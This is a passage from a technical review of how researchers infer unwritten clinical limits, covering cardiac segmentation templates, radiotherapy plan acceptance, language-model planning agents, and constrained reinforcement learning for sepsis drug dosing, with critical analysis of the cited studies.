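The proof also covers only the continuous deformation, not the finished mask. If a wall one pixel thick shrinks to 0.4 pixels, the determinant stays positive, but the wall may fall between two pixel centres and vanish from the mask. *Topology-preserving augmentation for CNN-based segmentation of congenital heart defects* (2019) shows a case where moving and resampling an expert's labels opened a false hole in the wall between the atria, the heart's two upper chambers.

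Meshes avoid the pixel problem by representing the heart as a surface made of triangles. *Bi-PT* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) deforms one patient's four-chamber mesh to fit another patient's heart. In 100 test hearts, no triangles crossed, and the average distance between the predicted and true surfaces was 1.41 mm. Without the smoothness penalty during training, about 0.5% of the triangles crossed, even though a theorem rules out crossings when the deformation is calculated exactly.

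### Hearts that no template fits

A template fixes the number of pieces and holes but not sizes or proportions, so a deformed ring can break Painchaud and colleagues' rules on dents and roundness. A template also requires every patient to have the same topology, but even a normal heart has slices at the base that a closed ring doesn't fit. *A Diffusion Model for Simulation Ready Coronary Anatomy with Morpho-skeletal Control* (2024) rules out templates for diseased coronary arteries because the arteries' topology differs between patients.

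Some congenital defects change the topology of the whole heart. The 2019 study describes a patient with one hole between the atria and another between the ventricles. The blood-filled spaces on the two sides of the heart are normally separate, but in this patient they join in two places and form a loop. No deformation of the normal template can match that shape without tearing or gluing. *Learning Whole Heart Mesh Generation From Patient Images For Computational Simulations* (2022) acknowledges that its template doesn't suit patients with a single ventricle. The template may also misrepresent the veins from the lungs, because it has four separate openings where they enter the heart.

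That study proposes choosing from several templates. *SV-Cine* (2026), which generates artificial hearts to train segmentation networks for single-ventricle patients, goes further and learns a template for each congenital diagnosis. A doctor or a program would have to diagnose the patient before using such templates on a new scan, and a wrong diagnosis could force the wrong topology on the segmentation.

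## Inferring what oncologists accept from past radiotherapy plans

A hole in a ventricle is always an error, so a developer can forbid it outright. Radiotherapy has written limits too, but oncologists approve plans that break some of them and may reject a plan that meets them all, so the standard they apply is partly unwritten. One way to infer it is to study which plans they have accepted and rejected.

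### The planner and the oncologist

Before radiotherapy, doctors outline the target and the organs at risk on a scan. The target contains the tumour, or the tissue where cancer cells may remain after surgery. The organs at risk are healthy organs that radiation could damage. A planner then uses software to choose the directions, shapes and strengths of the beams. The dose, measured in grays (Gy), should be high in the target and low in the organs at risk, but these aims often conflict because the beams have to pass through healthy tissue.

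Written guidelines mostly consist of dose-volume limits, which restrict how much of an organ may receive more than a certain dose. In *Learning Acceptability Criteria from Good and Bad Decisions*, Mahmoudzadeh and Ghobadi (2022) give examples from breast cancer, with a prescribed dose of 42.4 Gy. No more than 25 cubic centimetres of the heart may receive over 21.2 Gy (half the prescribed dose), and no more than 0.5% of the target may receive over 45.79 Gy (108% of the prescribed dose).

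The planner gives the software a list of objectives, each with a dose value and a weight, and the software looks for the beams with the lowest total penalty. If the result isn't good enough, the planner changes the objectives and runs the software again. The finished plan goes to an oncologist, who accepts it or returns it with instructions about which doses to change. This can take several rounds.

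Each hospital has its own guidelines, which are the same for every patient, and oncologists decide how closely to follow them. An easy case may allow much lower organ doses than the guidelines require, but an organ that overlaps the target may be impossible to spare, so even expert plans break written limits. *RadOncGym* (Miao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) checked expert reference plans for 60 patients with head and neck cancer against ten clinical criteria. The plans met 73.7% of the individual criteria, but only 15.0% of the plans met every criterion that applied.

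### Working back from decisions to limits

The feasible region is the set of decisions that satisfy every constraint. Written guidelines define one such region for radiotherapy plans, and the oncologist's unwritten judgement defines another. Mahmoudzadeh and Ghobadi tried to recover the second region by inverse optimization, which works back from observed decisions to the goals or constraints that would explain them. Earlier inverse optimization studies in radiotherapy had mostly inferred goals, such as how much weight a planner puts on each organ, and had used only accepted plans. This study assumed that the goal was known and inferred the constraints from both accepted and rejected plans.

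The model describes each plan by a list of metrics, such as the highest dose to the heart. In the simplest version, every limit is linear:

a₁ × metric 1 + a₂ × metric 2 + … ≥ b

The program has to find the weights a₁, a₂ and so on, and the threshold b, for several limits at once. Every accepted plan has to satisfy all the limits, but a rejected plan needs to break only one, because a single bad dose can be reason enough to refuse it.

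The program expresses "at least one" with an on–off switch for every pairing of a rejected plan with a limit. When a switch is on, the plan does not have to break that limit, and at least one switch per plan must stay off. The program searches for a combination of switch settings, weights and thresholds that works. It needs at most one more limit than there are rejected plans, and often far fewer, because one limit can exclude many plans.

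The region must also be convex, so any blend of two plans in it is also in it. No convex region can fit the data if a rejected plan is a blend of accepted ones. Mahmoudzadeh and Ghobadi assume that this doesn't happen, reasoning that a rational decision-maker has a consistent standard, and they suggest removing any conflicts from the data beforehand. But a hospital's records contain the decisions of several oncologists, who may each be consistent and still disagree with one another, and removing the conflicts would hide that disagreement.

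### Several regions fit the same decisions

An invented example shows what the method can and can't recover. Suppose an oncologist has judged five plans by their tumour and heart doses, and the written guidelines ask for at least 40 Gy to the tumour and at most 20 Gy to the heart.

| Plan | Tumour dose (Gy) | Heart dose (Gy) | Meets both guidelines | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 38 | 10 | no | accepted |
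| B | 41 | 14 | yes | accepted |
| C | 44 | 22 | no | accepted |
| D | 40 | 18 | yes | rejected |
| E | 43 | 24 | no | rejected |

Changing the two guideline numbers can't explain these decisions. Both of plan D's doses lie between those of A and C, so any pair of separate limits that admits A and C also admits D. A trade-off between the metrics does work:

heart dose ≤ 2 × tumour dose − 66

This rule allows 2 Gy more to the heart for every extra Gy to the tumour. The heart limit is 10 Gy in plan A, 16 in B and 22 in C, and all three plans pass because they stay within their limits. Plans D and E exceed their limits of 14 and 20 Gy, so both fail.

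Other rules fit the five decisions equally well but give different results for new plans. Plan F delivers 42 Gy to the tumour and 20 Gy to the heart, and plan G delivers 48 Gy and 28 Gy.

| Rule | Plan F | Plan G |
|---|---|---|
| Heart ≤ 2 × tumour − 66 | refuse | accept |
| Heart ≤ 2 × tumour − 63 | accept | accept |
| Heart ≤ 2 × tumour − 66, and tumour ≤ 45 | refuse | refuse |

Mahmoudzadeh and Ghobadi choose among such regions by distance. For each rejected plan, the program finds the limit that excludes it by the widest margin, and it maximises the total of these margins. This pushes the boundary away from the rejected plans until it touches the accepted ones. In the example, this method favours the first rule over the second, so plan F fails. But the oncologist never judged a plan like F, so the refusal comes from the researchers' choice of distance. The method can't be used to choose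 between the first and third rules, because the extra limit on tumour dose doesn't exclude D or E by a wider margin. That choice would require a decision about a plan like G.

The method also requires that no plan in the region be better, for the given goal, than the best accepted plan or blend of accepted plans. This makes it better suited to imitating past plans than to judging new ones. If the goal is the lowest possible heart dose, the best accepted plan here is A, at 10 Gy, so the region can't include any plan with a lower heart dose. It would exclude a plan with 42 Gy to the tumour and 8 Gy to the heart, even though that plan is better than A on both doses.

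### A test on five breast-cancer patients

The researchers tested the method on plans for five breast-cancer patients. Clinicians had found four of the plans acceptable and rejected the fifth, and that patient received a different treatment, delivered during breath holds. The researchers made 20 altered copies of each plan by randomly changing its doses by up to 20%, and gave every copy the same label as its original. Including the originals, this produced 105 plans, 84 labelled accepted and 21 rejected.

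Eight written limits applied to the target, the cavity left by surgery, the heart and the lung. No accepted plan met all eight. Every accepted plan met both heart limits, but only 30 to 57% met each of the others. (With four real accepted plans, the percentages would have to be multiples of 25, so these figures must include the altered copies.)

The program inferred ten linear limits on 14 metrics from a random 60% of the plans, and the researchers tested them on the other 40%. On average, 98.4% of the test plans that met the limits were labeled "accepted", and 94.2% of the accepted plans met them. Over 50 random splits, the lowest average score was 95%, for the share of rejected plans that the limits excluded. According to the paper's abstract, the method can lead to "nearly guaranteed clinically acceptable plans for future patients".

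The test is far too weak to support that claim. Versions of the same plan appear in both the training and test sets, so the test doesn't measure how the method would perform on new patients. The method still did well when it learned from only 20% of the plans, and the researchers suggest that its built-in structure lets it learn from little data. But a random draw of 21 plans from this set includes at least one version of each of the five originals about 97% of the time, so nearly every test plan would still have had another version of the same original in the training set.

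No clinician reviewed the copies, either. A clinician who accepted a plan might well refuse it with 20% more dose to the heart, so 100 of the 105 labels are assumptions. A rule that accepted every plan would be right 80% of the time, because 80% of the plans are labelled "accepted". The ten limits contain 150 weights and thresholds, inferred from five real decisions, only one of which was a refusal. Any metric on which that one patient stood out could "explain" the refusal, whatever the clinicians' reason was.

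A fairer test would hold back every version of one patient's plan and predict the decision from the other four patients. This can't work for the patient whose plan was rejected, because the program would have no rejected plans left to learn from. The study needs more patients, since adding versions of the existing plans wouldn't fix this.

The paper is also inconsistent in several places. One table lists 100% of the rejected plans as meeting the guidelines, although its footnote and the text say that no test plan met them. An illustration shows a rejected plan that meets every guideline and an accepted plan that breaks two heart limits, but the description of the data rules out both. The data therefore contain no example of an oncologist refusing a plan that meets every written limit, which was part of the motivation for the study. Such refusals may well happen in clinics, but the study provides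 no evidence of how often.

There is also reason to doubt the altered copies themselves. According to the paper, the minimum dose in the hottest 25 cubic centimetres of lung was at most 36.04 Gy in 40% of accepted plans, and the minimum dose in the hottest 45 was at most 38.16 Gy in 38%. Any plan that meets the first limit must also meet the second, because the larger volume includes the smaller one and so can't have a higher minimum dose. The second percentage therefore can't be smaller unless the limits are mixed up in the paper or the random changes produced combinations of doses that no real plan could have.

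The researchers also only checked which side of the boundary existing plans fell on, and didn't use the inferred region to make a plan. Optimized plans usually end up at the edge of the region, where a small error in the boundary matters most. Mahmoudzadeh and Ghobadi acknowledge that the region might fit the past data too tightly, and leave noisy decisions to future work.

### Predicting doses from past patients

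Knowledge-based planning also learns from past plans, but it predicts doses rather than what oncologists will accept. *Zero-Shot Large Language Model Agents for Fully Automated Radiotherapy Treatment Planning* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) says that it uses a library of earlier plans to predict the dose-volume histograms achievable for a new patient. A dose-volume histogram shows, for each dose, the share of an organ that receives at least that much. If a salivary gland lies close to the target, for example, the program bases its prediction on past patients with similar anatomy. The planner can then use the prediction as an objective for that patient instead of a general guideline.

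Such a curve doesn't record where in the organ the dose falls. *An Evidence-Driven Multi-Agent Compound AI System for Head and Neck Proton Radiotherapy* (Wang, Xiao and Chang, 2026) argues that this loss of detail can make the software produce inferior plans that people then have to correct. Newer models predict the dose at every point in the body. But there may be no set of beams that can deliver the predicted dose exactly, so a second program has to find a deliverable plan that comes close.

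Either kind of prediction depends on how good the past plans were. Suppose planners could have kept a gland to 22 Gy but usually stopped at 28 because they were short of time. A model trained on their plans will predict about 28 Gy for the next patient. If the planning software uses that prediction as its objective, it isn't rewarded for going lower, and the new plan becomes another 28 Gy example in the library.

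There is some evidence that accepted plans leave room for improvement. In *Improving Observed Decisions' Quality using Inverse Optimization*, Ahmadi, McNutt and Ghobadi (2024) started from existing plans for four prostate-cancer patients and tightened selected dose limits. Their program balances two aims:

minimize ω × distance from the existing plan − (1 − ω) × improvement

The weight ω lies between 0 and 1. A high value keeps the new plan close to the old one, which presumably reflects unwritten preferences, while a low value favours improvement. The new plans spared the organs more, with similar coverage of the target. Four patients are too few to show how often accepted plans can be improved, but they show that an accepted plan isn't always the best available.

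Past plans can also reflect habits that have little to do with anatomy. Yang and colleagues describe one in head and neck cancer. When a parotid gland, the largest kind of salivary gland, overlaps the target a lot, physicians sometimes write "minimize" instead of giving a numerical dose goal. Planners then put other organs first. A knowledge-based model trained on these plans might treat the parotid's high dose as an unavoidable result of the overlap, when the missing goal was part of the cause.

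Scoring a new plan against old ones has the same weakness. *Applications of Large Language Models in Radiation Oncology* (Ding, Holmes and colleagues, 2026) describes a system developed with 614 treatment plans that checks protocol limits and gives percentile scores. A plan could get a good percentile score and still give an organ an avoidable dose if most of the earlier plans did too.

### Language models as planners

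Since at least 2024, several groups have had language models do the planner's repetitive work of reading the doses, changing the objectives and running the software again. Yang and colleagues connected GPT-4.1 to Eclipse, a widely used commercial planning system, and tested it on 20 patients with head and neck cancer. For each patient, the model received the physician's goals and, at every step, the current doses and penalties and a history of its earlier changes, but it had no past plans to learn from.

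One patient's goals included a median dose of 16 Gy for the left parotid and a maximum of 45 Gy for the spinal cord and a margin around it. The goal for the pharynx was just "minimize". The model set an objective of 45 Gy for the pharynx and tightened it when the dose fell easily. The lower jaw had a limit of 70 Gy, and the model tried an objective as low as 58 Gy. The dose stayed near 70 Gy while the penalty rose sharply, so the model relaxed the objective to protect coverage of the target. The process took less than five minutes.

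The researchers had to give the model some of the planners' unstated knowledge. They told it to treat many of the physicians' numbers as reference values that it could miss or improve on, although the limits for the spinal cord, brainstem and jaw were strict. They also had to explain how the software behaves, including what they call its "hidden rules". For example, planners usually set an objective below the dose they want, because Eclipse squares the excess. If an organ receives 37 Gy and the objective is 35 Gy, the penalty is 2², or 4, and lowering the dose by 1 Gy reduces the penalty by 3. With an objective of 30 Gy, the penalty is 49 and the same change reduces it by 13, so the software gives much more weight to lowering the dose.

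When the researchers left out the guidance about the software, the plans became worse for every organ they measured. These are some of the average doses:

| Dose (Gy) | Clinical plans | Model with guidance | Model without guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spinal cord and margin, maximum | 44.9 | 44.5 | 48.9 |
| Brainstem, maximum | 22.1 | 24.6 | 27.6 |
| Left parotid, median | 22.7 | 19.2 | 23.2 |
| Larynx, median | 33.2 | 29.4 | 36.2 |
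| Pharynx, median | 47.5 | 39.9 | 49.2 |

With guidance, the model's plans matched or improved on the clinical ones for most organs, though not for the brainstem. A few written instructions were enough to pass on this tacit knowledge, but it covers how to operate the software, not which finished plans an oncologist would sign.

Other comparisons with human planners gave similar results. Ding and colleagues review a study by Wei and colleagues of 35 cervical-cancer cases, in which two language models were given a description of how physicists adjust a plan and five worked examples. The models averaged 10 and 16 minutes per plan. Their plans matched the dose more closely to the target and spread it more evenly than manual plans did, and most organ doses did not differ significantly.

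*Automated stereotactic radiosurgery planning* (Nusrat, Francisco and colleagues, 2025) tested an agent on 41 patients with cancer that had spread to the brain. Each plan delivered 18 Gy in a single session. With a reasoning model, the agent's plans did not differ significantly from human planners' plans in target coverage, maximum dose or two measures of how tightly the dose fits the target, and they gave less dose to the cochlea, part of the inner ear. When asked to improve the fit, this version checked limits in advance 457 times and weighed trade-offs 609 times, compared with 0 and 7 times for a model without reasoning. Records of these steps would help a person review the agent's work.

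Finding no significant difference in a few dozen patients doesn't prove that the plans are equally good. More importantly, these comparisons are based on dose measurements, whereas an oncologist looks at the whole plan. Two plans with similar measurements can differ in where a hot spot falls.

Miao and colleagues' benchmark shows how a score based only on written criteria can mislead. Their agent, which uses GPT-5.6 Sol, starts from a predicted dose and adjusts 12 weights for three targets, seven organs and two other regions. Across the 60 patients, each with ten different dose predictions, its plans met every applicable criterion in 20.5% of cases, compared with 13.0% when all the weights stayed at 1 and 15.0% for the expert reference plans.

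The agent thus did better than the experts on the list, but the plans with untouched weights also beat the experts on individual criteria, meeting 77.9% against 73.7%. Leaving every weight at its starting value seems unlikely to produce better treatment than an expert would, so the experts were probably aiming at something the list doesn't capture. The score also doesn't improve when a dose already below its limit is reduced further, though a physician who writes "minimize" wants that reduction. The agent ended with a lower weight on sparing the brainstem in 88% of cases. Miao and colleagues describe the results as benchmark gains, not evidence of clinical benefit.

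### Spoken and written corrections

If a list of criteria can't capture what a physician wants, the physician can look at the plan and say what is wrong with it. *Human-like AI-based Auto-Field-in-Field Whole-Brain Radiotherapy Treatment Planning* (Jafar, Qin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built for this. Whole-brain treatment is comparatively simple, with two beams from opposite sides of the head. A network trained on 55 patients first chooses four settings for the planning software, including the priority of target coverage and the number of smaller fields within each beam. The network learned from the settings that best reproduced physician-approved plans, so it too reflects past standards.

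A medical physicist reviewed the network's plans for 15 other patients. Eleven were acceptable without changes, three needed minor edits, and one was unacceptable because of hot spots and a relatively high dose to the lenses of the eyes. The process took about seven minutes per plan, compared with 15 for a human planner.

The user corrects a plan by speaking. One program turns the speech into text, and GPT-4o reduces the text to a short structured form. For example, "The target coverage is poor" becomes an entry that marks coverage as bad and organ doses as unchanged. The system then tries nearby values of two settings until the plan improves in the way requested. If none work, it returns to the original plan.

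The researchers show two such corrections. In the first, the speaker said that coverage didn't look great. The dose that reached at least 95% of the brain then rose from 28.5 to 30.2 Gy, just above the prescribed 30 Gy, while the average doses to the eyes rose by 0.2 Gy. In the second, the speaker wanted a lower dose to the eyes. The average fell from 23.3 to 18.9 Gy in the right eye and from 19.6 to 15.6 Gy in the left, while at least 95% of the brain still received more than 30 Gy.

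A medical physicist, not an oncologist, made both corrections, and two successes are little evidence of how often the system would misunderstand. The system also uses a fixed rule to turn a vague remark into a precise instruction. It converts a request for better coverage into an increase of at least 5%, whether the speaker was mildly dissatisfied or alarmed.

Wang and colleagues tried more demanding instructions for proton therapy of the head and neck. Their system first makes five plans for each patient. A language model then compares the current plan with the others, looks for one closer to the user's request, and proposes changes to dose limits and weights, which the user must approve. They wrote 50 instructions for plans from 21 patients and used 42 of them to train an open model, Qwen3-14B. They tested the trained and untrained versions on the other eight instructions but did not compare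 either version with human planners.

One instruction asked for less dose to four organs on or near the left side while maintaining target coverage. The untrained model misread a value from an earlier plan and set a maximum dose for part of the target below the target's minimum. None of the four doses fell by as much as 1 Gy, and the share of the main target that received the full dose fell from 94.2% to 85.2%. The trained model lowered the four doses by 0.5 to 5.5 Gy, and that share fell only to 93.6%.

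Training didn't make the model follow instructions reliably. Another instruction was to improve target coverage and reduce the dose to at least one eye lens. The trained model reduced the dose to both lenses but slightly worsened coverage. The untrained model improved coverage but raised the dose to both lenses and created a hot spot at 121% of the prescribed dose, above the limit of 115%. For a different patient, the two models made different trade-offs, and the researchers considered both clinically reasonable because physicians have different priorities. If so, the region of acceptable plans may differ for each physician, leaving no single region for a program to infer.

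These systems use a correction to repair the plan at hand, but they could also keep it as evidence of what the oncologist accepts. Mahmoudzadeh and Ghobadi's method uses only the fact that an oncologist refused a plan, although in practice the oncologist also tells the planner which doses to change. Suppose, in the invented example, that the oncologist had returned plan D and then accepted it once the heart dose was cut from 18 to 16 Gy. That would rule out the strictest trade-off, which allows the heart only 14 Gy at that tumour dose. A boundary with the same slope would have to move to at least 2 × tumour dose − 64, which would make plan F acceptable.

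## Inferring treatment limits from clinicians' records

An oncologist who refuses a radiotherapy plan leaves a record that inverse optimization can use. Doctors who adjust drugs at the bedside usually don't record the doses they ruled out. The chart lists the doses the patient received, so a program has to infer the doctor's limits from the doses that never appear in it.

### Learning to treat from hospital records

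Much of this research concerns sepsis, which doctors treat with fluids and vasopressors. Zhao (2026) explains in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* that sepsis became a standard test case because treatment takes many steps, the outcome matters and large collections of records exist.

Reinforcement learning trains a program to choose a series of actions that earns as much reward as possible. *Offline Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe-Critical Decision Making in Healthcare* (Fang, Liu and Gong, 2024) uses the usual set-up for sepsis. It splits the first 72 hours of each patient's stay into four-hour steps. The state at each step is the patient data given to the program, which consists of 48 items such as age, blood pressure and blood test results. The action is the total amount of fluid and the highest dose of vasopressor given during the step.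 A policy is a rule that picks an action for each state.

The reward comes from the SOFA score, which rates the failure of six organ systems on a scale from 0 to 24:

reward = −0.25 × tanh(S − 6) − 0.2 × (S′ − S)

S is the score now, S′ is the score four hours later, and tanh maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. The researchers chose 6 as the reference point because deaths rise sharply above it. The reward is about 0.16 when a patient improves from 8 to 6 and −0.64 when a patient worsens from 8 to 10. The program is designed to maximize the total reward over the stay, with each reward counting 1% less than the one a step earlier.

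Researchers can't try out a half-trained policy on patients, so they train it offline, using only records of what doctors did. Fang and colleagues used data from 14,313 patients in MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care stays.

### Doses that doctors rarely give

The researchers first checked a policy trained with DDPG, a standard method for problems in which an action can take any value. Typical vasopressor doses are 0.1 to 0.2 micrograms per kilogram of body weight per minute, and anything above 0.5 is high. Studies have linked doses above 0.75 to more deaths, though doctors give such doses mainly to the sickest patients. Sudden changes in dose can cause dangerous swings in blood pressure.

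| Share of decisions | Physicians | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|
| Dose above 0.75 | 2.27% | 7.44% |
| Dose above 0.9 | 1.71% | 7.40% |
| Change of more than 0.75 | 2.45% | 21.00% |
| Change of more than 0.9 | 1.88% | 20.62% |

The policy didn't just drift slightly past 0.75, since nearly all its high doses were above 0.9 as well. (The rate of sudden changes is hard to reconcile with the rate of high doses. A change of more than 0.75 has to start or end at a dose above 0.75, so each high dose can account for at most two of them. If 7.44% of doses are high, sudden changes should make up about 15% of steps at most, unless stays are very short. Fang and colleagues may have counted the two differently.)

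The reward helps explain this behaviour. It depends only on organ failure, so an extreme dose lowers the reward only if the records show patients getting worse afterwards. Few patients in the records received such doses, so the program's estimates of their effects are unreliable. The policy picks the dose with the highest estimate, which tends to be one that the program has overestimated. These errors can be large. Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, trained policies to choose drugs for stroke patients. The programs' estimates of how well their policies would do were 5 to 131 times higher than those from a separate evaluation.

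Fang and colleagues object to the obvious fix, a single cap on the dose, because it ignores how much each patient can tolerate. Physicians went above 0.75 in 2.27% of decisions, presumably for patients in severe shock whose blood pressure hadn't responded to lower doses.

### Adding a cost and a budget

Constrained reinforcement learning keeps the reward and adds a cost, a number that measures how risky an action is in a given state. The policy should:

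maximize the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

while keeping the expected value of c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + … at or below κ

Here r and c are the reward and the cost at each step, γ is the discount factor (0.99 in the sepsis example), and κ is the upper limit on the total cost.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that the budget, κ, determines whether the limit is hard or soft. If κ is the lowest possible cost, usually zero, no course of treatment may exceed it. If κ is higher, only the average cost must stay within it. For example, if an overdose has a cost of 1 and the budget is 0.02, a policy that overdoses one patient in 100 stays within the budget, however badly that patient fares.

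Zhao argues that limits on average cost may not be enough when a rare violation is severe, and that the program may also need to block individual actions. Zhao also warns against representing a strict clinical prohibition only as a large negative reward, because that would make it a soft constraint.

A limit also has to hold between decisions. If a program checks blood pressure only at the start and end of a four-hour step, it could miss a collapse and recovery in between. Wang, Kawano and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Limited Safe Continuous-Time RL for Dynamical Medical Treatment*, propose a stricter limit at each check, with enough margin that the patient will very probably stay safe until the next one. Their policy also sets the time of the next check.

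### Inferring the cost: an example with three doses

These methods need a cost function, which doctors may not be able to write down. Inverse constrained reinforcement learning is designed to infer it from their behaviour. The program trains a policy on the reward alone and compares its actions with the doctors'. It then assigns a cost to actions that the policy takes and the doctors don't, retrains the policy with that cost, and repeats this until the policy behaves like the doctors.

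Suppose doctors can give a certain kind of patient a vasopressor dose of 0.1, 0.3 or 0.9, with expected rewards of 1, 2 and 3. Experts don't always choose the most rewarding option, so the usual method assumes that they choose each permitted dose with a probability proportional to e raised to the power of its reward. The three doses then have weights of 2.7, 7.4 and 20.1. With no limits, doctors would therefore choose the highest dose 20.1/30.2, or 67%, of the time, but they never chose it in 100 recorded decisions.

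| Dose | Reward | Policy, round 1 | Doctors | Policy, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 9% | 27% | 27% |
| 0.3 | 2 | 24% | 73% | 73% |
| 0.9 | 3 | 67% | 0% | 0% |

The program assigns a high penalty to the 0.9 dose and none to the other two, which doctors chose more often than the policy did. Once the penalty rules out 0.9, the policy's choices match the doctors', and the process stops. In a realistic problem, with thousands of states and a continuous range of doses, a neural network estimates the penalty, and the program adjusts the estimate slightly each round.

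The program could also match the doctors by forbidding everything they never did. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes the usual remedy, which is to look for the smallest set of constraints that explains the behaviour. Suppose doctors also never gave a dose of 0.01, which has a reward of −3. The unconstrained policy would choose that dose less than 0.2% of the time anyway. Forbidding it would hardly improve the match, so the program allows it.

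### The Constraint Transformer

Most early versions of this method needed an environment where the policy could act freely and sometimes break the limits. They also evaluated each action using only the current state. Fang and colleagues designed the Constraint Transformer to avoid both problems.

They found that physicians gave quite different vasopressor doses to patients in the same recorded state, and they attribute this to the patients' histories. A dose of 0.6 may be a small adjustment for a patient who has been on 0.5 all morning and a dangerous jump for one who has had none. A program can't even recognize a sudden change without knowing the previous dose. The Constraint Transformer therefore reads the sequence of states and doses with a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models. It gives each step a cost based on everything up to that point, and a further layer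 decides how much each step should count:

total cost = w₀c₀ + w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + …

The program also needs examples of behaviour that breaks the limits, but the records don't label any. The researchers trained a second model on the records to predict the next dose, the patient's next state and the reward, given the recent history and the total reward still to come. They then set that total unrealistically high, which pushes the model to generate more aggressive courses of treatment, each ten steps long. Training raises the penalty for the generated courses and lowers it for the real ones.

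The generated courses count as violations because of the unrealistic target, not because a clinician judged them unsafe. The researchers report that most of the generated doses were within the normal range and only some were inappropriate for the patient. It's also unclear how much the target matters. When they raised it from 1 to 50, the policy's combined score on their main measure rose from 54.3% to 55.1%, less than the typical variation between runs.

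The learned cost rose with patients' death rate, which Fang and colleagues take as evidence that the cost reflects the quality of doctors' decisions. But it also rose with the SOFA score and with lactate, a sign of poor circulation. A cost that mostly measured how ill the patient was would show the same pattern, and it would be a poor guide to which doses were wrong for that patient.

The researchers then trained policies with different penalties. One hand-written rule gave a penalty of 1 for more than 2,000 millilitres of fluid in four hours and another 1 for a vasopressor dose above 1. The resulting policy never gave a dose above 0.75 or changed the dose by more than 0.75, but only because it gave almost no vasopressor. Its highest dose was 0.0011. Fang and colleagues blame the rule for treating all patients and all excesses alike. That criticism is fair, but it doesn't explain why the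 policy gave almost nothing when it could have given 0.9 without a penalty.

With the learned cost, the rates of high doses and sudden changes also fell to zero. The highest dose was 0.11 and the largest change was 0.10. The researchers consider this policy more appropriate and not overly conservative. It is certainly better than giving no drug, but 0.11 is near the bottom of the typical range, and doctors sometimes give at least seven times as much. A policy that never exceeds 0.11 would undertreat patients in severe shock. Doctors' own doses would often break such a limit, so the two zero rates don't show that the program found the doctors' limits.

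Fang and colleagues also tested whether patients did better when their doctors' doses were close to the policy's. They took equal numbers of patients who had survived and died, ranked them by the gap between the doctor's dose and the policy's, and counted the survivors in the closer half. Chance would give 50%. The policy with the learned cost scored 60.0%, 8.85 percentage points more than DDPG. But the same type of policy with no cost scored 58.9%, so most of the improvement came from the type of policy rather than the inferred limits. The test also favours cautious policies, as did the test of Tan and colleagues' sepsis policy, because survivors were usually less ill and needed lower doses.

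### Scoring a policy that nobody has used

Off-policy evaluation estimates how well a policy would do from records of patients whom doctors treated in their own way. One method, importance sampling, gives more weight to patients whose treatment happened to resemble the policy's. Suppose doctors chose a certain dose for 20% of patients in some state, and the policy would choose it for 60%. A patient who received that dose gets a weight of 0.6/0.2, or 3. If this happens at three steps in a row, the weight is 3 × 3 × 3, or 27. A patient who received a dose that the policy would never give has a weight of zero. The estimate is then a weighted average:

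estimated value = Σ(weight × total reward) / Σ(weight)

A few patients can dominate this average. The effective sample size shows how badly:

effective sample size = (Σ weight)² / Σ(weight²)

If one patient has a weight of 27 and 99 others have weights of 0.01, the effective sample size is 1.07, so the estimate depends almost entirely on one patient. In Rhee's stroke study, the effective sample size was 0.21% of the actual sample, and Rhee rejected importance sampling for that reason. *Agentifying Patient Dynamics within LLMs through Interacting with Clinical World Model* (2026) also uses a version of importance sampling that rescales the weights at every decision instead of once per patient, to make the estimate steadier.

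Another approach, fitted Q-evaluation, trains a model to predict the total reward that would follow each action if the policy made all the later decisions. It needs no importance weights, but its predictions may be wrong for treatments that are rare in the records. A doubly robust estimate combines a prediction model with importance weights. *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making* (2025) explains that the estimate is called doubly robust because it is accurate if either the weights or the model is good. It may be inaccurate if both are poor.

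Fang and colleagues compared ten policies on the sepsis records. These are five of them, with higher scores being better:

| Policy | Importance sampling | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|
| Learned cost | −3.51 | −3.08 |
| Deep Q-network, a standard method | −3.79 | −0.14 |
| Random doses | −3.84 | −0.35 |
| Always the maximum dose | −4.62 | −0.19 |
| No drugs | −4.58 | −1.55 |

The policy with the learned cost ranked first under importance sampling and last under the doubly robust estimate. Fang and colleagues emphasize the first result and don't discuss the second. Neither ranking is believable, because giving every patient the maximum dose ranked second under the doubly robust estimate, and random doses beat three of the four standard learning methods under importance sampling.

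Another of their results contradicts the maximum dose of 0.11. They report that the policy's vasopressor doses differed from the doctors' by 1.13 (a root-mean-square average), compared with 0.32 for a policy that gives no drug. If the policy's doses never exceed 0.11, they could differ from the doctors' by at most 0.43 (0.32 + 0.11). Either the two results are in different units or come from different versions of the policy, or one of them is wrong.

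Even a stable estimate can mislead. Rhee evaluated a policy for choosing among six drug strategies using the records of 44,894 stroke patients in South Korea. Fitted Q-evaluation gave the policy a small but statistically significant advantage over physicians, of 0.0101 (p = 0.0002). The reward depended mainly on disability after three months, which depends heavily on how severe the stroke was. When Rhee subtracted the part of the outcome that the patient's condition on admission could predict, the advantage fell to 0.0025 and was no longer significant (p = 0.29). Rhee estimates that the adjustment may also remove about a quarter of any real benefit, which would not be enough to explain a drop of three quarters.

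Zhao finds that most work on treatment policies relies only on retrospective estimates like these. Researchers can also test a policy on simulated patients, but evidence about whether real patients do better when clinicians use it matters most.

### Forbidden, disliked or merely unusual

Even with better evaluation, an inferred limit would not explain why doctors never gave a treatment. In the example with three doses, doctors never gave 0.9. That dose may be dangerous for these patients, or the hospital's protocol may not allow it. Doctors may dislike it, perhaps because they were trained elsewhere to add a second drug instead. Or it may be a reasonable choice that rarely comes up.

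A hundred decisions are too few to tell whether the dose is forbidden or doctors just value it less. If they valued it at −2 instead of 3, they would choose it about 1.3% of the time, and about a quarter of 100-decision samples would not include it at all.

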